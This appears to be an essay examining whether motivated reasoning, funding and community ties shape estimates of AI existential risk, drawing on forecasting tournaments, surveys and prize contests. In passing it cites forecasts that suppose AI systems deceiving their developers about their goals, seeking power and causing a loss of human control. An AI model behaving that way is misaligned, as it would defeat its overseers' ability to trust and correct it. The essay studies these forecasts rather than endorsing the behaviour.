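Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. In Kunda's account, people can't believe something just because they want to, so they try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Their wish affects which memories, facts and rules of reasoning come to mind. Students who want to expect good grades, for example, may remember more of their successes than their failures. They feel objective because they don't notice that a different wish would have brought up different memories.

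Slight biases in individual judgements can add up. Suppose two people start with a 5% estimate of AI risk and read the same ten arguments, five for danger, which should each double the odds, and five against, which should each halve them. The first person would prefer a high estimate. They double the odds for each argument for danger, but divide them by only 1.5 for each argument against, and finish at 18%. The second would prefer a low estimate, has the opposite bias, and finishes at 1.2%. An unbiased reader would still be at 5%. The two estimates differ by a factor of about fifteen, although neither person ignored an argument or said anything they didn't believe.

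Someone who makes an honest error would have made it whichever answer they preferred. A deliberate exaggerator believes the risk is 10% but says it is 30%, while a motivated reasoner says 30% and believes it. In a private bet, the exaggerator should therefore use a lower figure than in public, but the motivated reasoner would use the same one.

Greater care reduces some errors. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected that they would have to justify their answers stuck less closely to an initial figure when they estimated probabilities. In related experiments, this expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence. It may therefore not help a researcher who first has to defend an estimate after ten years in the field.

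Motives are hard to prove, even in a laboratory. In the 1970s, critics argued that people's earlier beliefs could also explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. Similarly, a researcher who accepted the case for AI danger years ago will find a new warning plausible because it fits what they already think, whether or not they want it to be true.

### Four alleged motives

Critics suspect that money, status, a sense of mission and sunk career costs raise the AI safety community's estimates. Each motive predicts something different.

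| Alleged motive | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Salaries and grants | People's estimates fall once their income no longer depends on AI risk, although they have learned nothing new |
| Status | Estimates rise when people join a group that admires high ones, and fall when they leave it |
| Sense of mission | People who find the most meaning in the work give reassuring evidence less weight than equally strong alarming evidence |
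| Sunk career costs | Among people who know the same arguments, those whose skills are useless elsewhere give higher estimates |

All four tests require comparing people with similar knowledge, or following the same people over time. Otherwise knowledge could explain the result, because people who stay in the field longer tend to gain knowledge, income and reputation together.

Financial incentives also favor very high risk estimates less than critics suggest. A researcher who depends on a safety grant has an obvious reason not to conclude that the risk is one in a million. But a funder who thought catastrophe was certain would have no reason to pay for research to prevent it. The most convenient estimate for a grantee is therefore one that makes the risk serious but leaves the research some chance of reducing it.

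### What people in the community have reported

Carla Zoe Cremer, who wrote "Democratising Risk" (2021) with Luke Kemp, gave the best-known account of how dissent can hurt those who voice it. The paper criticised the study of existential risk for lacking a rigorous and safe methodology. More than twenty people reviewed it, and the published version was the 28th. Cremer and Kemp sought out about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. Cremer reported that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over whether to publish and whether EA funders would turn against them and their institutions.

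Some reviewers, often senior scholars, told Cremer and Kemp privately that criticising central figures in EA could make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. The same people tried to prevent publication. Cremer said she and Kemp didn't know whether the fear of losing funding was justified, and that many other reviewers in EA had engaged with the arguments and improved them. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, replied that her account pained him and offered to fund critical work on longtermism.

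This is good evidence that some people in the field were afraid of losing funding. Such fear can silence critics even if no funder would have punished them, and MacAskill's offer helps only those who hear of it and trust it. Critics without secure jobs have the most to lose. Members who later wrote another critique, more than 20,000 words long, did so without pay, and most either had precarious grant-dependent work or were living on savings while they applied for funding.

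Cremer's account doesn't show that the fear changed anyone's estimate of AI risk. The paper was about the field's methods, and a scholar who keeps quiet about a doubt can still allow for it in a private forecast. The silence is a greater danger to other people's forecasts, because those people never hear the doubt.

Nuño Sempere observed that people's estimates of AI risk often rise after they move to the San Francisco Bay Area, an effect that has more to do with status than money. As further evidence of social pressure, he quoted a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) who had since left. The co-founder wrote that CFAR's workshops on clear thinking had a usually hidden aim of making people scared of AI in a particular way and possibly recruiting them to projects like MIRI's.

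Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had heard conflicting stories about CFAR and thought this one was unfortunately realistic. But neither of the two CFAR workshops he attended, in 2013 and 2018, seemed dishonest to him. Sempere didn't think that other groups, such as 80,000 Hours, had gone wrong in the same way. An 80,000 Hours adviser wrote that they tried to explain their reasons and to stop people from deferring to them too much.

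A co-founder can report what the organisers intended, but not how many participants became more worried than the arguments justified. Following people who later moved away from the Bay Area could help show this. If social rewards had raised their risk estimates, those estimates should fall after they leave, whereas increases based on what they learned about AI should last. People who had moved to the Bay Area for a partner's job would be especially informative, because they didn't choose it for its views on AI.

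Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues open *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads about superintelligence, finds the community's web forums and takes a job building language models. Each step leads naturally to the next, and nobody has to lie to the student or pay them for an opinion.

In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed about the study. Ahmed said that some outsiders came to the community for funding. Some computer science professors used Future Fund money to buy themselves out of teaching, and thought of it as an ordinary grant without looking into the ideas behind it. She also said that forum users sometimes advised one another not to mention a project's links to EA. Readers who don't know about such a link can't take it into account when they judge the work.

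Ahmed and the other guests on the podcast are strong critics of the community, and they complain of similar pressures. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which her study appeared, said that earlier reviewers had often found the issue's papers too negative about AI researchers. Authors on either side may find it hard to tell whether a reviewer dislikes their conclusion or thinks the paper is weak, and this is also true of some of the resistance that Cremer and Kemp met.

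Testimony can establish that somebody issued a warning about funding or tried to stop a paper, but not how often this happens, because people with uneventful experiences rarely write about them. It is even less useful for detecting motivated reasoning, since biased researchers will sincerely report that they weighed the evidence fairly. Admissions from within the field are somewhat more convincing than accusations from its opponents. Some AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named insularity and too little independent thought among the field's mistakes.

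### Reasons to prefer a low estimate

AI companies have much more money at stake than AI safety groups do, and their financial incentives mostly favor low estimates of AI risk. A company and its staff would find it hard to justify their work if they accepted a 20% chance that the company's products would lead to human extinction. Low estimates also help the company argue against regulation. An employee who owns shares could lose a lot of money if the public became frightened enough to stop the company's work.

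Some critics think that talk of catastrophe serves AI companies. In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue that existential risk doesn't threaten business models, because either AI stays controllable and profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. Companies can also look responsible by funding safety research. This works only while the danger seems remote, because people who expected a catastrophe within a few years might demand a halt to development. A company therefore benefits most from a risk that makes its products sound powerful but doesn't seem to justify halting development.

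Some people in the industry have high risk estimates anyway. The journalist Jasmine Sun has spent time in Silicon Valley's AI subcultures, where some researchers think their technology might kill everyone but keep building it. In an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Sun describes a man who thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans, though she doesn't believe this view is common in the labs. Someone with this view has less need to lower his risk estimate, because he has changed his mind about how bad the outcome would be.

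Others leave their companies. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In October, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading labs.

Giving up such a job is a sacrifice, so a resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a public statement alone. It makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, but not motivated reasoning, because people who reason this way believe their conclusions. A person who resigns over safety may also gain status among people who share the concern. If many worried employees follow Bengio's advice, the average estimate of risk inside the companies will fall without anyone there changing their mind.

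Most people have no career at stake, but they would still rather not be in danger. Kunda cites an earlier psychologist's example of how a smoker might reason away the idea that smoking is harmful. Deciding that AI catastrophe is science fiction can bring similar relief. But believing in it also appeals to some people. The CFAR co-founder thought the organisation had used the end of the world to make itself seem important.

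Bensinger accepts that the AI safety community exerts some social pressure, but thinks the rest of society exerts more in the opposite direction. The idea of AI killing everyone sounded very strange to him, and he found it easier to weigh the arguments on both sides once he had thought through concrete scenarios and had colleagues to discuss them with. If his experience is typical, people who move to the Bay Area may be escaping a bias instead of acquiring one. He doesn't insist that it is, and accepts that Sempere's account of his own experience could be right.

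Bensinger and Sempere would both expect estimates to rise after a move to the Bay Area, so a rise wouldn't show which of them is right. Bensinger is probably right about people who discuss AI mostly with sceptical friends and colleagues. But someone whose employer, housemates and friends all work on AI risk has much less reason to care whether the rest of society finds the idea ridiculous.

### The opposite charge against the main funder

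MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, accuses Open Philanthropy and much of EA of allocating funding according to estimates that he thinks were far too low (*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, 2025). His examples are Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, with a median date for advanced AI about thirty years away, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that views of this kind would govern MIRI's chances of a grant. He thinks the staff were earnest but didn't realise how hard it was to keep their beliefs free of "what plays well with our funders and friends".

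Toby Ord replied with the results of a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Eight median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected advanced AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, saw the two reports as honest attempts to reason in public, but he granted that having a big funder as their source complicated matters somewhat.

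These replies are good evidence that opinions varied, but Yudkowsky had asked whether anyone with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Future Fund is a partial counterexample. Earlier that year, it had published a 15% estimate of existential catastrophe if human-level AI arrived by 2070, which is above the 10% Yudkowsky complained about, but it gave such AI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2043.

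People may also have had strategic reasons to keep their views private. One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

Yudkowsky has a stake in this dispute, since MIRI sought money from the funder he criticises. Even so, his complaint is compatible with Cremer's. A funder with moderate views could disadvantage both people who think existential risk research is unsound and people who think catastrophe is nearly certain. Its funding would then push estimates toward the middle instead of steadily upward.

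### Paying people to disagree

Two longtermist funders offered prizes for changing their minds about AI. Beckstead announced the Future Fund's 2022 contest, which used his own probabilities as its starting point.

| Claim | Starting estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
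| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The fund offered $500,000 for any published analysis that moved one of its estimates to a set threshold, and more for larger changes. Lowering the first estimate from 15% to 7% means dividing the odds by 2.3, while raising it to 35% means multiplying them by 3. So on paper, it was slightly easier to win by arguing that the risk was lower than by arguing that it was higher.

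The Future Fund conceded in its announcement that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. As a check, a panel of superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment, an outside company, would independently review some of the most popular entries and identify anyone who should have won. The Future Fund kept the final decision on its own prizes.

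One commenter pointed out that the contest ignored other ways to change the fund's priorities. Showing that making AI safe would cost ten times as much would reduce the value of each dollar as much as lowering the risk estimate from 15% to 1.5%, but it wouldn't win a prize, because the prizes were only for moving the listed probabilities. Another worried that entrants would attack arguments the fund didn't hold, and that the fund would then take their failure as evidence that it was right. The fund collapsed before the deadline, so the contest never showed whether its staff would have changed their estimates.

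Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor with $225,000 in prizes. Entrants could write about the probability of AGI by 2043 or about the risk of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges were anonymous employees from both the global health and the longtermist teams, and their estimates of the catastrophe risk already ranged from about 5% to 50%. Entries earned two thirds of their marks for raising considerations that changed a judge's beliefs and one third for clarifying the underlying concepts.

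Schukraft (2023) reported 135 entries in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared one first prize of $50,000 for arguing that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within thirty years. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour.

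David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff won the second prizes, of $37,500 each. Wheaton put the chance that AI would by default deceive its developers about its goals at under 1%, and Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of a takeover from comparable cases. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates each won $25,000. Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people probably doesn't pose an existential risk, and Bates examined how uncertainty about each step affects the overall risk. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI.

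When a commenter asked how far the entries had changed those views, Schukraft answered that Open Philanthropy had no single view and that the winners hadn't collectively moved the judges "a ton". He added that the winners were more sceptical than the judges because the contest had looked for the best challenges to the judges' views. The funder was therefore willing to reward people who thought it was too worried. But the judges' views may have changed little because the panel was biased, or because a fair panel found the essays weak or had already heard the arguments. Publishing each judge's estimate before and after reading, with reasons for any change, would have helped outsiders work out which explanation was right.

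Several commenters thought the winning essays were weak. Zvi Mowshowitz stood by a rebuttal he had written to the essay on financial markets and regretted not entering it in the contest. Zach Stein-Perlman considered some of the winners very weak evidence even if they were basically right, and worried that people would defer to them because of the funder's status. Ted Sanders defended the markets essay, arguing that investors have a strong financial incentive to be correct. Another commenter was upset that the choice of winners made the funder look less worried just as the danger was becoming urgent.

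When the contest opened, David Thorstad asked for a broader judging panel, warning that like-minded groups that choose their own members are prone to groupthink. He said foundations offering scientific prizes would normally appoint at most one or two of their own people as judges and fill the other places with outside experts. An organiser shared his concern about groupthink but replied that the contest was meant to update Open Philanthropy's thinking, and that outside judges would find it harder to represent its point of view.

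Thorstad answered that this would find the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling, which may not be the ones that are compelling. His distinction is important, but outside judges wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because the funder would still have had to decide whether to act on their verdict. The Future Fund's plan for an outside panel was a sensible compromise. The panel couldn't control the fund's money, but it could have shown the public when it found an argument persuasive and the fund didn't.

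The prizes were also small next to the funder's ordinary grants. They totalled $300,000, including the award to the Forecasting Research Institute. That is less than a thousandth of the $336 million that Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say Open Philanthropy has directed to alignment research. A $50,000 prize might reward a few months of work on the sceptical case, but it wouldn't fund a career spent on it.

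## How estimates vary with who is asked

If commitment to AI work raises people's risk estimates, groups with weaker ties to effective altruism should give lower ones. They often do, but they also differ in what they know about AI, how practised they are at forecasting, and which question they answered.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most detailed comparison in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Rose Hadshar reverses these numbers in a post written with the Institute, but 88 superforecasters answered the tournament's AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.) The experts were 32 specialists in AI, 12 each in biological and nuclear risk, 9 in climate change, and 15 who studied long-run risks in general.

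Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them within their own group, either superforecasters or experts, before joining mixed teams and finally reading what other teams had written. They could revise their numbers at each stage. The Institute promised bonuses for accurate short-run forecasts, but forecasts for dates as late as 2100 couldn't be checked in time to pay people. For the later dates, it also asked participants to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded those who came closest, a method known as reciprocal scoring.

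The table shows median forecasts for 2100, and the experts in each row are specialists in that risk. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left, and catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity died within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
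| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The two groups disagreed far more about the near future. Their median estimates of human extinction from AI by 2030 were 0.0001% and 0.02%, a 200-fold difference. Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion.

If a community devoted to AI had inflated the experts' estimates, the gap between experts and generalists should have been unusually wide for AI. It was in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups' estimates was about the same for nuclear war, which is not the community's top priority. The groups agreed only about asteroids and other natural causes, for which both could consult a long record. Specialists in any unprecedented danger may give higher estimates than generalists, because worried people choose the field or because specialists know more.

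The nuclear comparison is not decisive, because it rests on about a dozen specialists, whom the Institute recruited in the same way as the AI experts. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. A community concerned with existential risk could therefore have raised the experts' estimates of several dangers.

### How much could EA ties explain?

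About 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

Meetup attendance could explain the whole eightfold gap between the two groups' AI extinction estimates only if attendees' estimates were, roughly estimated, more than 500 times as high as those of otherwise similar people who had not attended. The groups' attendance rates differ by 33 percentage points. If attendees' estimates were 30 times as high, that difference would create a gap of 30⁰·³³, or about threefold, when calculated on a logarithmic scale.

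But the 42% covers all 80 experts, while the 3% median comes only from the AI specialists. If 70% of those specialists had attended a meetup, a thirtyfold effect would be enough to explain the whole gap. Attendance is also a crude measure of a person's ties, since it includes people who went once out of curiosity and leaves out those who have read LessWrong for ten years without meeting another reader.

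Comparing attendees with non-attendees within each group would be more informative. Superforecasters who had been to a meetup are especially interesting because they have the same forecasting record as their colleagues. But there were only about eight of them, and even a large difference between them and other superforecasters wouldn't show whether they became worried through EA or went to the meetup because they were already worried.

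### Who took part

The Institute contacted research labs, university departments and organisations working on existential risk, and also advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, and analysts then chose experts based on their publications and work history. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the result was a convenience sample. It represents experts who were willing to spend four months forecasting, not experts in general.

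Karger thinks self-selection could have biased both groups toward the middle. Some of the most worried experts may have declined to take part because they had better uses for their time than arguing about probabilities. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't serious. If these cases are typical, the true gap between the two populations is wider than the one in the table.

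A commenter on the Institute's announcement suspected selection bias, mainly among the experts. Superforecasters already spend their free time on forecasting tournaments, but joining one is an odd choice for an expert with a demanding job. Experts who do join may be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The commenter suggested recruiting academics in unrelated fields for comparison. If those who joined also gave high estimates, the willingness to join would explain some of the experts' concern.

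During the tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. This makes it hard to tell how much the remaining experts changed their minds, but the dropouts didn't create the gap between the two groups. In the first round, before any discussion, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was already 6% among experts and 0.5% among superforecasters.

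Some participants also doubted how much the experts knew about AI. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. But he met only a small fraction of the participants, and the Institute says its sample included well-published AI researchers from leading labs.

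If the experts gave higher estimates because they understood AI better, they should also have forecast its progress more accurately. Karger expected them to do so on some questions. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

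### Predicting what others think

Reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict other people's forecasts, offers another way to look for the influence of a like-minded community. People who mostly talk to others who share their concern may think it is more common than it is. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. These participants' own forecasts were extreme only over the long range.

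Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. A forecast for 2100 carries almost no such risk, so the same reasoning also applies to confident sceptics.

The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, it was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters.

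Someone who trusts reciprocal scoring as a measure of accuracy should therefore move toward the sceptics. An experiment that Karger described provides some support for the method. In it, 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions. Those rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as those rewarded for being right, and better than those with no reward.

 

For existential risk, however, high scores are a poor reason to dismiss the experts. The top fifth of AI experts had only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored higher because they predicted one another better, while both groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small group who often discuss forecasts together, so their high scores may show only that they know one another well.

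### Superforecasters who read the case for concern

Superforecasters might give low estimates because they haven't studied the arguments. Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy allows a partial test of this explanation, because it breaks the case for AI risk into steps that a reader can accept or reject.

Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that powerful AI systems able to plan and act would be feasible by 2070, and an 80% chance that people would then have strong incentives to build them. He put the chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones at 40%, and the chance that some unsafe systems would seek power in highly damaging ways at 65%. Multiplying these four probabilities gives about 14%. He then factored in the chance that this damage would lead to a permanent loss of human control, and the chance that such a loss would be an existential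 catastrophe, which reduced his estimate to about 5%.

Good Judgment, the company that was to choose the Future Fund's outside panel, had 21 superforecasters review the report. Their median estimate, published in 2023, was about 1% by 2070, so unfamiliarity with the arguments does not fully explain superforecasters' low estimates. But reading one report gives much less exposure to the arguments than years in the field, and the estimate was still higher than the tournament's 0.38% by 2100, though it covered a broader outcome than extinction.

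### Machine-learning researchers

The research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed people who published machine learning papers at leading AI conferences, whether or not they were worried about existential risk. Greaves and MacAskill cite the first survey, from 2016, which had 352 respondents. About 17% of the researchers invited to the 2022 survey replied, and their median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%.

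The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents, 14% of the roughly 20,000 people invited. Half of them gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This is higher than the 3% from the tournament's AI experts, but the survey question covered a broader outcome and had no deadline. If the result is representative, people outside the community also give substantial estimates of AI risk.

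Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes critics of a survey by AI Impacts. Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds have supported AI Impacts, and some researchers suspected that the funding had influenced the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because many questions reflected the perspective of people worried about existential risk. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven took part but later regretted it because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen.

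Katja Grace, the lead researcher, replied that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers are concerned about existential risk. She also said she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people think.

A funder can't change the answers of thousands of researchers directly, so any bias must come from the questions or from who responds. Dietterich's refusal is an example of the second. Suppose researchers who would answer 5% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others. Since they made up half of the respondents, they would be only a third of those invited. The true median would then be below 5%, though this alone probably wouldn't lower it to the superforecasters' level. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, thought busy senior people were less likely to answer.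 This could bias the results in either direction.

The format of the questions is a bigger problem. The 2022 edition asked people to divide 100% among several outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance would have to enter 0.0001% and make the other figures add up to 99.9999%, and most people would round to 0% or 1% instead.

In 2023, some respondents instead gave the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10%, twice as high as for the general question, even though this outcome is a special case of the general one and can't be more likely. Describing a mechanism probably made the danger easier to imagine. Many of the differences between groups that people attribute to background are about as large as this effect.

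Field mostly asked AI experts in a 2025 survey whether they agreed with statements, so the survey doesn't provide a comparable probability. 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the AI safety community's central ideas, so most of those who agreed had not heard of it. Safety researchers were still the least likely to call the risks overstated.

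### Percentages, odds and reference events

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger wording effect among the public, and it extended beyond AI. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when people answered in odds, a factor of 750,000.

The Institute asked for odds instead of percentages and, at the same time, began showing people eight to ten unlikely events with known probabilities, such as being killed by lightning. Commenters often attribute the drop to the use of odds alone. When the Institute later removed the least likely of these events, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything on your list" rather than any particular number.

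Reference events can also improve an estimate. When Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was around 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. AI extinction has no correct figure to check against, so nobody can tell whether the public's first or second answer was closer.

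An Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller in the tournament because experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could be enormous. If odds reduced the experts' estimates ten-thousandfold and the superforecasters' a thousandfold, the employee would be right, but the published figures would still be useless. Karger said in 2024 that the Institute hadn't yet tried the experiment on either group.

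Wording can explain a gap between groups that answered identical questions only if it affects one group more, as it might if experts are more inclined to think in whole percentages. But experts gave 0.004% for extinction from natural causes, so they can use very small numbers when the record supports one. It is uncertain whether they would do so without a record.

### A broader panel in 2026

In 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey that runs until 2028. At its launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists, 119 people working on AI policy and 60 superforecasters. The Institute looked for people with high standing in their fields, such as highly cited scientists and economists at leading universities. The policy group includes staff from organisations close to EA, such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy,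 and from organisations critical of EA, such as AI Now.

The sample is still not random, but it relies less on people drawn to a tournament about existential risk. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave these probabilities that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years.

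| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, still below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 for one of the same size. This is some evidence that the tournament recruited unusually worried experts. The comparison isn't exact, because the panel includes many economists and policy staff, while the tournament figure comes from 30 AI specialists and didn't assume a particular rate of progress.

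Forecasts seem to vary little by profession. In the panel's first three waves, the Institute compared the four expert groups' forecasts of AI progress and found statistically significant differences in only 7.8% of cases, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individuals disagreed much more than the groups did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between individuals and the other half to each person's own uncertainty. But these forecasts were about AI progress, and professions could still differ in their forecasts of catastrophe.

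The Institute's summary gives no superforecaster median for catastrophe, but it gives one for a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public. But in 2022, superforecasters gave a lower probability of AI extinction than either of the other groups. They evidently expect serious accidents but doubt that one would kill nearly everyone.

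Estimates can depend more on how the outcome is defined than on which experts are asked. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 AI experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", and the last is easy to satisfy. This result isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 12%, which is for a different event.

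### Forecasting practice and community ties

The groups differ in at least two ways that could affect their estimates: their ties to the community and their forecasting experience. Some forecasters, such as Nuño Sempere, have both. On Metaculus, a forecasting website popular with rationalists, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe was roughly 4% to 6% around the time of the tournament.

| | Weaker ties to the community | Stronger ties |
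|---|---|---|
| Practised forecasters | Superforecasters: 0.38% extinction, 2.13% catastrophe | Metaculus: 4–6% catastrophe; Sempere: about 10% by 2070 |
| Others | Public: 2% extinction; machine-learning researchers: 5% extinction or disempowerment | AI safety researchers (2020 and 2021 surveys): 10–30% existential catastrophe or similar loss |

Estimates are higher in the right-hand column for both practised forecasters and others, as the feedback charge would predict. They are also higher in the bottom row, so forecasting practice seems to matter as well. The tournament compared experts with superforecasters, who differed in both respects, and therefore couldn't separate the two. (The definitions vary too much for the table to show the size of either effect.)

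The table also cannot show whether people with stronger ties were worried before they joined, learned more about AI, or absorbed their friends' views. The low estimates from superforecasters are equally hard to interpret. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, which works well for elections and wars but could mislead them about a technology with no close precedent.

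Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available estimates of future biological catastrophes. Karger notes that many of the paper's results depend on whether Clancy uses the experts' or the superforecasters' figures, and advises anyone choosing between the two to try both and be less confident if the conclusion changes.

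Superforecasters and experts mostly agreed on the top priority among existential risks. When the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they imagined distributing $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts, and only in the survey after the tournament. The superforecasters, who had few ties to EA and a median extinction estimate of 0.38%, still favoured more work on AI, although the Institute didn't ask them to choose between AI and malaria.

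## Whether structured debate changes estimates

If worried experts and sceptical forecasters disagree only because each group knows things the other doesn't, their estimates should move closer together once they exchange arguments. But if they start from different assumptions about the world, or trust different people, they could still disagree no matter how much they discuss it.

### What an exchange of arguments can settle

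*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Two people can quickly agree on a definition or look up a fact. A causal premise, such as whether a highly capable AI would seek power, is much harder to settle because nobody has seen such a system.

People who agree about the evidence can still give very different estimates. Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and another at 0.1%. They then see a test result that both consider ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The first person should move to 77% and the second to 1%. The gap grows from 25 to 76 percentage points, although neither has made a mistake. After three such results, their estimates would be 99.7% and 50%.

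If a structured debate doesn't bring the two sides' estimates closer together, that is evidence that missing information doesn't fully explain their disagreement. But loyalty to a group would produce much the same result as different starting assumptions, so the debate can't be used to determine whether bias is the cause, or which side is biased.

### Four months of discussion in 2022

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically.

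Some people blamed the tournament's format. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes one participant, Damien Laird, who saw fewer comments and chat messages as the tournament went on. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and doubted that they could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

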